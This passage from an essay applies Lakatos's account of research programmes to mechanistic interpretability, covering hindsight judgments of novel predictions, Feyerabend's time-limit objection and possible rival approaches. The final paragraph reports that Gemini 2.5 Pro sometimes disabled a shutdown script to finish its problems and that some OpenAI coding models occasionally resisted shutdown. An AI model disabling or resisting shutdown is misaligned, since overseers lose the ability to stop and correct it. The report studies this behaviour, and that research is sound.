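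The neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and colleagues faced the same problem in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2023), which applied Lakatos to their field's use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had pointed to networks that fail to behave like people, and defenders to networks that predict brain activity well. Doerig and colleagues thought this argument was misplaced, because particular networks belong to the protective belt. They took the core to be a commitment to neural networks as a language for stating testable theories of how the brain computes, and judged the programme highly progressive.

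The core that Doerig and colleagues describe is broad enough to unite a diverse field, but so broad that it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it. The core proposed for interpretability is a stronger claim, since a network might turn out to have no features that people can understand, and fewer researchers hold it. Doerig and colleagues also had the advantage of describing their own programme. The comparison shows that one can apply Lakatos to a young field organised around a tool, but their favourable verdict is not evidence about interpretability, because the two fields have different evidence. Neuroscientists can check a network against recordings from a brain, while interpretability researchers can record everything in a network and still have no correct explanation to compare with theirs.

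### Predictions judged in hindsight

Lakatos's standard depends on whether a prediction was new, which is hard to judge because researchers usually write their papers after they have the results. Zahar's amendment makes this harder, because novelty then depends on what the researchers were trying to explain when they built the theory, and readers can seldom know that. The researchers themselves may misremember a lucky result as a prediction.

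The philosopher John Worrall suggested asking instead whether the fact in question was used to build the theory, which is easier to check. By this test, Makelov and colleagues deserve more credit for the nearly equal split in their illusory direction, which they derived without data from GPT-2 small, than for the match with ROME's edits, which they partly built in. Dated records help too. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary separates what they wrote before the later analyses from what they added afterwards, and Eftekharizadeh fixed his decision rules before looking at his final data. Failed predictions, such as Smith and colleagues', are fairly credible without a record, because researchers have little reason to invent them. Much of the earlier history has no such safeguards, so judgments about what was new in it remain uncertain.

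### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, complained that Lakatos's standards have no force without a time limit. If a degenerating programme may recover, nobody can ever say that its supporters ought to leave it rather than wait a few more years. Lakatos accepted that scientists may reasonably stay with such a programme, provided they admit how badly it is doing. He added that journals may decline their papers and foundations may refuse to fund them.

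Lakatos called a programme stagnating if it keeps producing work but only explains, after the event, what was discovered by chance or by a rival programme. Nanda's team described something similar in its own research. For about six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, the team made its autoencoders more accurate but learned little about whether they could provide an interpretable account of any activation. On Lakatos's view, a period like that is a bad sign but not a reason to abandon the programme.

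Feyerabend's complaint is correct if one expects the appraisal to guide what people do. The exchange between Gao and Google DeepMind shows why it can't. They largely agree about the record. Gao concedes that current methods score zero on the strictest tests, and Google DeepMind concedes that ambitious work might succeed with enough time and investment. They disagree about which approaches are worth pursuing. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, gives extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI will arrive in two to five, and tries to decide within two weeks whether a new direction is promising. One of the readers who sided with Gao thought an approach was promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort. Lakatos's account helps to describe the record, but these choices also depend on how urgent one thinks the problem is.

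### The missing rival

Lakatos thought scientists should reject a programme, even one doing badly, only if a rival explained the programme's past successes and predicted more. It is hard to say what that rival would be for mechanistic interpretability.

Representation engineering is the most obvious candidate for a rival programme because Hendrycks and Hiscott proposed it as a replacement. They pointed out that models often behave much as before when someone removes entire layers, which fits their view that single components reveal little. But representation engineering looks more like a branch of the same programme, because it also treats concepts as directions in activation space. It keeps the first half of the proposed core and drops the circuits. It also does not yet explain why some circuit explanations worked, such as the one behind the prediction that a second mention of "Mary" would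 confuse GPT-2 small.

Methods that ignore a network's internals are a clearer alternative. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The prediction from this explanation held, and it required no features or circuits, although another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Such methods can explain particular behaviour better than mechanistic ones, but they do not address how a network represents things it has not put into words, which superposition and the workspace account are meant to explain.
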